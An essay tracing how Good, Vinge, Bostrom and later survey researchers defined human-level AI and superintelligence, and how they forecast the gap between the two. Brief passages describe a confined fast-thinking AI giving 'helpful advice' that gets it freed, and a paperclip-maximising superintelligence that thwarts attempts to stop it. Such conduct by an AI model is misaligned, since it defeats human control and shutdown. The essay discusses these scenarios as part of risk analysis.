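# Human-Level AI and Superintelligence as Two Stages in Writing on Catastrophic Risk

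## How early writers divided the path to advanced AI

People who write about the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have usually described the path ahead in two stages. In the first, machines match humans across most cognitive tasks, which is commonly called human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the second, machines far surpass the best human minds in practically every field, which is usually called superintelligence. How much people could learn and prepare between the two stages depends greatly on whether the gap lasts decades or days.

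The worry that machines would overtake humans predates the division of AI's development into two stages. The timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins in 1863 with the novelist Samuel Butler, who expected machines to hold "the real supremacy over the world" one day and wanted every one of them destroyed. Butler expected this to happen slowly, "in the course of ages", and did not divide it into stages. The two stages emerged about a century later, over some forty years, mainly in the work of the statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

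### Intelligence, existential risk and intelligence explosion

In these writings, "intelligence" means what a system can do, whether or not it feels anything. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good recalled that Alan Turing set aside the metaphysics of whether a computer could think and counted it as thinking if it could answer questions over a teleprinter much as a human would. Good also judged motives by behavior. To the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, he replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and that machines could perhaps feel pleasure and pain. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. A machine without consciousness could meet his definition and be just as dangerous.

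Describing machines as "reaching" and then "passing" the human level also assumes something like a single scale of intelligence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of the field, criticises Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil for seeming to assume that all intelligent agents can be ranked along one dimension, and for not discussing intelligence at any length.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom catalogued such risks in 2002 and included AI as one of them. Some writers use the term only for extinction, while others extend it to any large risk to the species. Humanity could lose its potential even if everybody survives. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of a "false utopia", which people might now judge desirable but in which they would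 have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

For the early writers, an intelligence explosion connected human-level AI to superintelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defined it as a rapid increase to far more than human intelligence, which happens because each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Recent usage can be looser. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also includes cases where the process only multiplies the speed of progress, or where the gains quickly fade.

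### Good's machines, 1959 to 1965

Two remarks from around 1950, both in Muehlhauser's timeline, come close to this two-stage division. The mathematician John von Neumann said in 1949 lectures that automata below a critical size could only build automata simpler than themselves, while above that size the process could "become explosive". Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing's remark separates the start of machine thinking from the later point at which machines overtake humans, but it does not describe the first thinking machine.

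Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, is the text of a lecture given at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. Most of it concerns the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, but near the end Good considered what would follow if the work succeeded. Once somebody had designed a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Good thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

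For Good, a machine passes this threshold when it designs a better machine, whether or not it can do anything else that people do. He did not define the threshold by comparison with a human being. He guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, so it would arrive between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. This estimate assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

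In the lecture, Good also expected "only a very short transition period" between having no really capable machine and having large numbers of superb ones, because he supposed that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was near the critical size. He wanted this period to be longer, and argued that simulating intelligence on ordinary general-purpose computers was especially important because it would extend the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

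His premise about usefulness has not held up, because machines became useful in designing machines while people were still doing much of the designing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how AI systems already help write the code for new ones, and leading companies talk of giving an AI system more and more of the work of building its successor. "Good enough" now looks like a matter of degree, which makes it harder to say when anyone has reached that point.

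By 1962 Good had divided the path into several stages. He noted that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He therefore thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but going on to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At this stage science would develop explosively, by which Good meant far faster than ever before.

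He guessed the date would be 1978 and put the cost at about half a billion dollars, give or take a factor of ten (10^(8.7 ± 1.0), as transcribed in a study of past AI forecasts by Muehlhauser (2016)).

The ladder roughly anticipates a claim Bostrom made forty years later, that most of the difficulty lies below the human level and little of it between an ordinary mind and an exceptional one. It is weak evidence for that claim, because the time natural selection spent on a stage is a poor guide to how hard engineers will find it, and the small percentage is a guess. The ladder also fit poorly with what computers could do in 1962. Good remarked that a small lizard is totally unable to play draughts, yet he had opened the same essay with computers that could play draughts and prove elementary theorems, and no one had built a machine with a lizard's abilities. He also allowed that machine intelligence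 might have a ceiling, in which case machines would be fantastically useful for retrieving information but uninspired at most other things, though he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

Later writers quote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people and could design machines better than itself. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

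Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine sets only the upper threshold, and his argument starts from a machine that has already crossed it. The famous paragraph contains almost nothing about how people would get from a machine as clever as a person to one far cleverer. Good gives a limited answer a little further on, in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical. But if people could build one at all, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could have ultraintelligence at double the cost, though he gave no calculation for the doubling. He introduces the human-level machine here, as a stage at which nobody would stop.

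Good saw both promise and danger in an ultraintelligent machine. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because it relies on the machine for advice on how to control it. Good also tried to estimate the machine's value. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". The machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make the human race redundant.

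In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat reads Good's opening sentence as a product of the Cold War, when Good thought problems such as the nuclear arms race were too complex for unaided human thought. Barrat also found a biographical note that Good wrote about himself in the third person in 1998. It was meant for an award ceremony, but nobody read it aloud there. In the note, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should now be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

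### The argument moves to human equivalence

In 1970 *Life* magazine brought a version with a clear human-level stage to a mass readership. It quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. The machine would then educate itself to genius level in a few months, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky vehemently denied having said it. Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence and found unquestionable errors elsewhere in the article, as well as testimony from another researcher that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. The passage is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed, but it shows that by 1970 a journalist could describe human-level AI and superintelligence as separate stages, months apart. In 1985 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff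 set out a longer series of milestones.

*Will AI kill us all* (2026) traces the warning of extinction by AI to a 1983 essay in which Vinge wrote that humans would soon create "intelligences greater than our own" and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", past which nobody could see. The warning is older, though, since Good had written of extermination in 1959. Vinge (1993) made a more distinctive contribution in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He observed that most of the controversy about AI concerned whether people could create "human equivalence" in a machine, and wrote that if they could, there was little doubt that they could construct more intelligent beings "shortly thereafter".

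That aside makes the argument depend on the first threshold. Anyone who grants a human-equivalent machine needs almost no further argument to accept a superhuman one, so a sceptic has to dispute the first step. The disputes Vinge reported were about that step. At a workshop in August 1992, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's raw power. The majority thought parity was ten to forty years off. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave the hardware short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that if this last group was right, there might never be a singularity. Progress in hardware would level off, and the result would look like a golden age but also be "an end of progress". Still, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after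 2030.

Vinge offered much less support for "shortly thereafter". He compared the coming change with the rise of humankind. Natural selection tests things in the world, while people run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would outpace people in the same way. The comparison suggests how quickly things might change once something smarter than a person is driving the change, but it does not explain the first step beyond the human level. Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies" for what would happen in the month or two, or the day or two, after the event.

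Vinge also listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, only the first of which involves a machine that matches a person: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The other three start with human beings and enhance them, which Vinge thought was very likely easier. The two-stage division describes the AI route, but a good part of Vinge's paper is about the alternatives.

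Vinge complained that Good had captured the runaway but not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The complaint is a little unfair, since Good had written of extermination and redundancy, though only in a sentence or two. Vinge devoted pages to these possibilities, and also distinguished a mind that is merely faster than a human one from a mind that is better in kind.

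### Bostrom's two questions

Vinge had pointed out that there were two steps, first to human-level AI and then to superintelligence, and Bostrom's 1998 paper gave separate evidence for each. Most of the paper concerns when human-level AI might arrive, and it approaches that question by calculating the brain's processing power. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, and signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second and carry perhaps 5 bits apiece. The product is roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a lower figure, 10<sup>14</sup>, by starting with the human retina, whose work engineers knew how to reproduce on a computer, and scaling up to the whole brain.

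The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Bostrom calculated that if speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He based his software estimate on neuroscience. Experiments in which one region of the cortex took over the work of another suggested that the brain uses a few general learning rules, and he estimated, as "a wild guess", that researchers would need fifteen years to learn enough about them.

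A separate, much shorter section, "Once there is human-level AI there will soon be superintelligence", covers how soon superintelligence would follow. It gives four reasons, none involving neurons or the retina: once human-level machines existed, they would help to build better ones, faster hardware would make them think faster, funding would rise sharply, and one machine could copy skills that another had learned.

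When human-level AI will arrive and how soon superintelligence will follow are separate questions, so evidence against an answer to one need not count against an answer to the other. Bostrom's postscripts bear on the first question but not the second. In 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power on schedule, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he explained that he had only meant to outline a case, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

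Bostrom also thought the politics might change at the first threshold. He expected profit and military advantage to easily overpower any resistance until AI reached human equivalence. Around that level, strong political forces might begin to oppose going further, because people might see superintelligence as a threat to human survival. He doubted they would manage to agree on a ban.

Five years later Bostrom wrote that getting from the technology of the day to human-level AI appeared much harder than getting from there to superintelligence. Superintelligence might therefore take quite a while to arrive, but the last part might go very fast, "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". He called this possibility of sudden emergence the singularity hypothesis and referred readers to Vinge.

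Bostrom's claim was that the second stage need not resemble the first. Half a century of slow progress towards human ability was no reason to expect another half-century of slow progress beyond it. The first stage could still take any length of time, so the claim was not a forecast that superintelligence was near. If Bostrom was right, nearly all the time for preparation falls before AI reaches human level, when the machines in question do not yet exist and the danger is hardest to study.

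The claim that the first stage was hard had more support than the claim that the second would be easy. By 2003, the field had been at work for nearly fifty years without producing a human-level machine. There was no track record for the second stage, and Bostrom described only how things appeared. He also observed that a superintelligence could improve its own source code and design better hardware, and that artificial minds are easy to copy. The point about self-improvement concerns a machine that is already superintelligent, so it does not explain how a machine would get there from human level, a gap Good had also left in 1965.

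The figure of days is also hard to reconcile with one of the mechanisms in Bostrom's earlier paper. He had argued there that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence even without further progress in software, because hardware would double in speed every 18 months and "a few more doublings" would be enough. Those doublings would take several years. "Soon" could therefore mean very different lengths of time depending on the mechanism, and the 2003 paper does not specify which one would take only days.

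### When, how fast, and which dangers

Dividing the path at two thresholds separates three questions, one of which is when machines will reach the human level. Early forecasts of this were poor, and the forecasters kept changing their dates. Muehlhauser reports that Good gave 1978 in his 1962 essay, some time before the end of the century in a 1965 prediction, and about 1994, plus or minus ten years, in a 1970 one. Strictly, these dates are for the intelligence explosion or the ultraintelligent machine. Good never dated human-level machines separately because he expected ultraintelligent ones to follow so soon after.

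Those failed predictions do not settle how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. A person can believe that human-level AI is a century away and that superintelligence would come within a week of it, or that human-level AI is close and will stay at about that level for a generation.

Some of the dangers these writers described could arise before superintelligence, while others depend on it. Vinge expected automation to replace higher and higher-level jobs on the way to superintelligence. Moravec wrote in 1988, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that machines "merely as clever as human beings" would have enormous advantages in competitive situations and so would threaten human existence. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turned first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.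 People could presumably switch off such a machine if it had only ordinary human ability, but the one Bostrom imagined could thwart any attempt to stop it.

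## What "human-level" means

Vinge and Bostrom wrote about the human level as a point that machines would reach at a particular time. Writers have defined that point by the computing power of the brain, the abilities of a person, or the work people do for a living. A machine could meet one of these standards years before it met another.

### The computing power of a brain

In 1998, Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power by counting the bits its neurons send one another. His figures for neurons, synapses and signals multiply to 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits a second, which he gave as 10<sup>17</sup> operations. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, which makes much of the signalling redundant.

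Moravec's figure, 10<sup>14</sup>, is a thousand times lower than Bostrom's, and the difference depends on what engineers would have to simulate. Divided among 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, Bostrom's figure comes to a million operations per neuron per second and Moravec's to a thousand. Engineers need the higher figure if they simulate every neuron separately. The lower one is enough only if they can replace blocks of about a thousand neurons with equivalent programs that need less computation, as robot-vision programs do for the retina's edge detection. Bostrom cautioned that engineers might not be able to find these shortcuts until they had built a whole working brain, in which case the first human-level machine would need the higher figure.

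Computers passed Moravec's figure by 2005, within the years Bostrom had given. Bostrom had also warned that researchers working on general AI might have to wait up to a decade longer for machines that fast, and that decade had passed by 2015. Muehlhauser, writing in 2016 for the funder Open Philanthropy, cites a calculation by the research group AI Impacts that computing power on Moravec's scale already cost about $3 an hour. Human-level AI had not appeared, and Muehlhauser was confident that it would not appear within ten years. Bostrom's range of dates for the higher figure ended in 2024. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, still thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived.

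In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom also gave a much higher estimate of the computing power needed. He described Blue Brain, a project to simulate neurons in much finer detail, and calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. His estimates therefore differ by a factor of 200,000, which is nearly eighteen doublings, or 18 to 26 years of progress at the rates he assumed.

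Bostrom attributed AI's stall in the 1970s to hardware. The computers of the time had about the power of an insect's brain, and they achieved roughly insect-level intelligence. If hardware were the whole explanation, AI should have approached human-level intelligence as computers approached the power of the human brain. But Bostrom also said that superintelligence requires software as well as hardware, and Chalmers thought software was the biggest bottleneck. Muehlhauser passes on the example of the honeybee, whose brain computers had probably matched in power for quite a while, though nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could fend for itself in the wild and build a home with others.

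Better software also reduces the hardware a task needs. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a fixed level of performance would take about 59,000 times less computing after ten years. A machine might therefore reach human level with far less computing power than a brain has, or fail to reach it with far more.

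### The abilities of a person

Chalmers compared performance rather than hardware. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The human level in his scheme is therefore a range, from the intelligence of an average human to that of the most intelligent human.

Chalmers assumed, for the sake of argument, that some measure gives every system a single value for intelligence, and he judged intelligence only by behaviour. Such a measure would make the threshold exact, but without one, somebody has to choose which person to compare the machine with, and on which tasks. *A Definition of AGI* uses a "well-educated adult", which is a higher standard than Chalmers's average human, and bases its scoring on a psychological model of human cognition.

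Genewein and colleagues measure human-level AI against the median human on most cognitive tasks, a standard that gives odd results when applied to one task at a time. The median person cannot remove an appendix or read a legal contract in Finnish, so a machine could match that person at either task and still be useless at it. For specialised work, the comparison is only meaningful if it is with someone who does that work.

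### The work people do

The best-known survey definitions compare machines with workers. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the phrase "human-level" because it was hard to define and put some researchers off, and "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because respondents would associate those terms with particular camps. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

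This wording has its own problems. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. A typical human cannot fly an airliner, so respondents presumably pictured a typical pilot, but the definition does not mention one. Müller and Bostrom also later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most existing professions or the professions in which most people work. A machine that could replace shop assistants, drivers and clerks might cover a large share of workers but only a small share of professions.

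Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) made that definition stricter in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. Their 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This replaced "most professions" with "every task" and "as well as" with "better", and added the requirement that machines be cheaper. The tasks included physical ones, and the same survey asked about folding laundry and driving trucks. The full definition, reproduced in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), excludes any aspect of a task in which being human is an advantage in itself. Without that exception, HLMI could remain out of reach forever because of a single job that people want done by a person.

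Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. But the survey's aggregate forecast gave even odds of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122. The gap remained when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues polled 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with medians of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to full automation also requiring businesses to deploy the machines. However, the definition in the 2017 paper requires only that such machines "could be built". A more likely explanation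 is that people imagine something different when they think about jobs than when they think about tasks, which is a reason for caution about any single survey date for human-level AI.

Other forecasters have changed the definition further. Muehlhauser quantified Müller and Bostrom's version and allowed the machine up to six months of training for each job. *Forecasting AI Progress* counted machines "collectively", so a set of specialised systems could qualify even if none of them was general. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* kept the label HLMI but excluded physical work.

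| Definition | Human standard | What the machine must do | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Average human | Match overall intelligence | None |
| Müller and Bostrom | Typical human | Most professions | None |
| Muehlhauser | Median-skilled worker in the job | 95% of occupations on the US government's list | 10,000 times the worker's cost |
| Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every task | Below the worker's cost |
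| *Forecasting AI Progress* | Median paid worker of 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | None |
| AI Futures Project | Humans | Every cognitive task | None |

Muehlhauser pointed out that the right numbers depend on the purpose. Somebody interested in the job market might ask when machines could replace median workers in 70 percent of occupations, at the same cost as a human and after a year's training. Somebody worried about losing control of AI might pick only a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and ask whether a machine could match a 90th-percentile worker in each after a month's training, whatever it cost.

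### Slow, expensive and copied minds

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so by his definition a machine that can do everything a person can, but a hundred times more slowly, is human-level. It would still fail at many professions, such as teaching and ambulance work, because a task that takes a person an eight-hour day would take it more than a month of continuous running. Whether it is human-level under Müller and Bostrom's definition depends on how many professions can be done that slowly.

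The slow mind also shows that human level depends only loosely on hardware. By Moravec's figure, it needs only 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second, and the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>. With the right software and enough memory, somebody could have run a slow human-level mind that year. If processors then doubled in speed every 18 months, the same program would have matched a person's speed about ten years later.

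Now suppose the machine works at normal speed but costs more than a worker's salary. It meets Chalmers's definition but not Grace's. Muehlhauser's definition allows it to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker, or $500 million a year for a job that pays $50,000. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a machine at Muehlhauser's limit would take between six and seven years to become as cheap as the worker. Two forecasters who disagreed only about how much a human-level machine may cost could therefore put its arrival that far apart.

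Cost matters a great deal in predicting when machines will replace workers, but it matters less for some of the dangers. A government or a large company might well pay hundreds of millions of dollars a year for one machine that could do AI research or break into computer systems, though nobody would pay that much for a machine to do accounting. Good's remark that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical was about ordinary work such as accounting.

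The definitions in the table depend only on how well a machine does its work, so copying it ten thousand times doesn't change whether it meets them. Yet ten thousand copies amount to the workforce of a large company. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy has the original's memories as well as its code, so people need to train a specialist only once, and the copies can pool what they learn afterwards. Ten thousand copies of the slow mind would do as much work as a hundred people, although each copy would still take a hundred times as long as a person to complete any single chain of reasoning.

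*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives the example of a forecast that a human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were "easy to copy and cheap to run". Almost all of the effect comes from the copying and the low cost, since a single human-level machine that nobody could copy would put only one person out of work.

It may also be unclear whether to measure a single model or a group of them. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model can. Such a group could reach human level even if every member was below it, and a group of human-level members could be well above it. In the second case, calling the technology "human-level" would be accurate for each member but would understate what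 the group can do.

### The uneven capability profile

Most of these definitions require a machine to match people at a long list of tasks, but machines reach human level at different tasks at different times. The researchers in Grace's survey expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, driving a truck by 2027, working in retail by 2031 and performing surgery by 2053. On those dates, AI would have had 29 more years to improve at translation by the time it caught up with surgeons.

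Muehlhauser argued that, wherever forecasters put the cut-off for human-level AI, a machine that has just reached human level at the last occupation on their list will probably be vastly superhuman at many or most of the others. AI would seem to "woosh" past the milestone, and there might never be a time when it was about as capable as a person at everything.

It is therefore hard to say when the first stage begins. If it begins when a machine first matches people at some demanding task, it began years ago, since AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are superhuman in their domains. If it begins when machines match people at the last remaining task, they will by then far surpass people at nearly everything else, and much of what the early writers expected from superintelligence may already have happened. Any starting point in between depends on which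 tasks one chooses to require.

Muehlhauser made an exception for the case where the abilities most relevant to AI self-improvement are the last to reach human level. AI would then be superhuman at most things but still need people to design its successor, though he thought a fast takeoff would remain possible. Grace's respondents did expect AI research to be automated late. Their median estimates for automating the AI researcher's job ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, compared with 31 to 46 years for the surgeon's. These estimates are difficult to reconcile with their forecast for HLMI, which covers every task, including AI research. Later developments also count against them, since Genewein and colleagues describe the automation of AI research as already under way.

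### The AI of late 2026

The AI of late 2026 is a good test because it is extraordinarily strong in some areas and weak in others. Genewein and colleagues list achievements that include a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Outside mathematics, AI systems translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

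An average person could not do any of this, and very few specialists could do the mathematics. Yet when Google DeepMind launched a platform for essays about AGI in September 2026, its opening essay said that current systems still failed at some basic tasks, but that those gaps would probably close soon. Legg was one of the platform's three directors.

Under Grace's definition, HLMI has clearly not arrived, because a machine that fails at one basic task has not mastered every task, no matter how many proofs it produces. Müller and Bostrom's definition is harder to apply. Mathematics is one profession among hundreds, and the software results cover parts of a few more, so somebody would have to go through the other professions and count. Applying Chalmers's definition requires a way to weigh theorems against everyday tasks, and he did not propose one.

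Legg's scale runs from "minimal AGI" through "full AGI" to superintelligence. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

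The order of Legg's scale makes sense for people, because almost anyone who can settle a famous conjecture can also do what most people do in an ordinary day. AI has developed in a different order. It can now do some of the exceptional things on the list for full AGI, but it still can't do some of the ordinary ones required for minimal AGI. Proving a conjecture is different from inventing a theory, and *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Legg's colleague, proposes a more demanding standard for AGI, an "Einstein Test". Even so, the work left before minimal AGI seems to be mostly filling in gaps. A system that filled them would presumably keep its strengths in mathematics and programming, so it would be very different from an average person when it first qualified. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg,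 agree that the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks".

### Whether a rough threshold is enough

Genewein and colleagues do not think the vagueness of "human-level" matters much. They treat intelligence as a continuum and use a theoretical measure that Legg devised with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. An agent's score is its average performance across all tasks that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. They do not calculate any scores, but use the measure to argue that if superintelligence is far enough above the human level, nobody needs to know exactly where the human level is.

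This is a good reply to the objection that vague edges make the two stages meaningless. It is less convincing about the uneven profile, because a machine could match a person's average score while excelling at half the tasks and failing at the rest. How dangerous the machine was would depend on which tasks it excelled at. Genewein and colleagues themselves say that progress may be "jagged and non-uniform".

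The reply is also about the gap in ability, but preparation depends on the time between the two stages. Müller and Bostrom asked their experts how likely superintelligence was within two years of HLMI and within thirty. If the interval is thirty years, a six- or seven-year disagreement over what human-level AI may cost still leaves most of it for preparation. If it is two years, superintelligence could arrive before any human-level machine became as cheap as a worker, and anyone waiting for Grace's threshold would miss the whole interval.

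A rough threshold is least useful to people who want to act when AI reaches it. Bostrom thought it conceivable that strong political opposition would form at around human equivalence, but he wrote that the path has no "natural stopping point" at which opponents could plausibly call a halt. AI's uneven abilities make his remark more persuasive, because there may be no day on which a machine is visibly at human level. Anyone who wants to stop or slow down at that stage needs a threshold they can test, and Muehlhauser's short list of dangerous occupations is easier to test than general intelligence. Good's 1959 threshold is similar but has only one item, the ability to design a better machine.

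## What "superintelligence" means

Writers disagree about what counts as superintelligence, even though a machine far above people would be above them by almost any measure. They differ on whether to compare the machine with one person or with thousands working together, and on whether a mind that is only faster than a human one qualifies. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) argues that the literature often uses "AGI", "superintelligence" and Good's "ultraintelligence" interchangeably, and that this obscures the question of what will happen once AGI exists.

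### Bostrom's definition and what it excludes

In 1998 Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a brilliant theorem-prover that could not negotiate or persuade would probably fall short. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of, so a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue could all qualify.

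Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass people at all intellectual activities, whereas Bostrom's "practically every" allows some exceptions. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates this with an imaginary superintelligence that is better than a human in 17 of 20 domains. A superintelligence can therefore have uneven abilities too. Bostrom did not specify how many exceptions he would allow or which ones, though a machine whose few weaknesses included persuasion or computer design would be very different from one that was only bad at poetry.

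In 2003 Bostrom explained that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was not a superintelligence because it was smart only at chess, and even there it was not vastly better than the best humans. Better programs can overcome the second limitation, sometimes quickly. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, point out that Go programs went from strong amateur to superhuman play within months. But a program that can only play chess or Go is too narrow to be a superintelligence, no matter how well it plays. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* calls such narrow systems "savants" and includes pocket calculators and protein-folding predictors among them.

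Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but he thought they were not integrated enough to be intellects and did much worse than one person in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to a later book by Bostrom, has an example that shows why talking to one scientist, or to a company's receptionist, is different. If somebody steals chewing gum from Target, the American retailer, an employee can react as fast as any other person, but the organisation adds no problem-solving at that moment. Its problem-solving happened months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures that put the employee there.

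This exclusion depends on how integrated a group is, and Bostrom offered no way to measure that. Under his definition, a network of computers counts as one intellect but a network of people does not. That is reasonable if the computers exchange information much faster than people do. The definition does not settle whether a large group of AI systems that cooperate as loosely as colleagues in an office would count as one intellect.

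### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one but faster, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than speed. He used the weak kind to argue that people could not safely keep a superhuman machine locked up. Suppose somebody is confined to a house with only limited contact with the outside, and the captors think a million times more slowly, so that five years for the prisoner is less than three minutes for them. Vinge had little doubt that over a period of years, by the prisoner's clock, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

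A mind no better than a human one could therefore be dangerous because of its speed alone, but Vinge thought the difference between weak and strong superhumanity was profound. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would take about nine hours, and the dog would presumably still be unable to read, because speed gives a mind more time to use the abilities it has. Vinge added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

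People may not be in the dog's position. Unlike dogs, they write down what they learn and build on one another's work, and in this way they went from counting on their fingers to quantum mechanics with much the same brains. A thousand years of human life does add up to insights nobody had at the start. A fast human mind could also study how minds work and do the rewiring itself.

Vinge found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like. He expected such minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. It might then make little sense to ask whether there was one intellect or several, and Bostrom's reason for excluding companies from his definition would be hard to apply.

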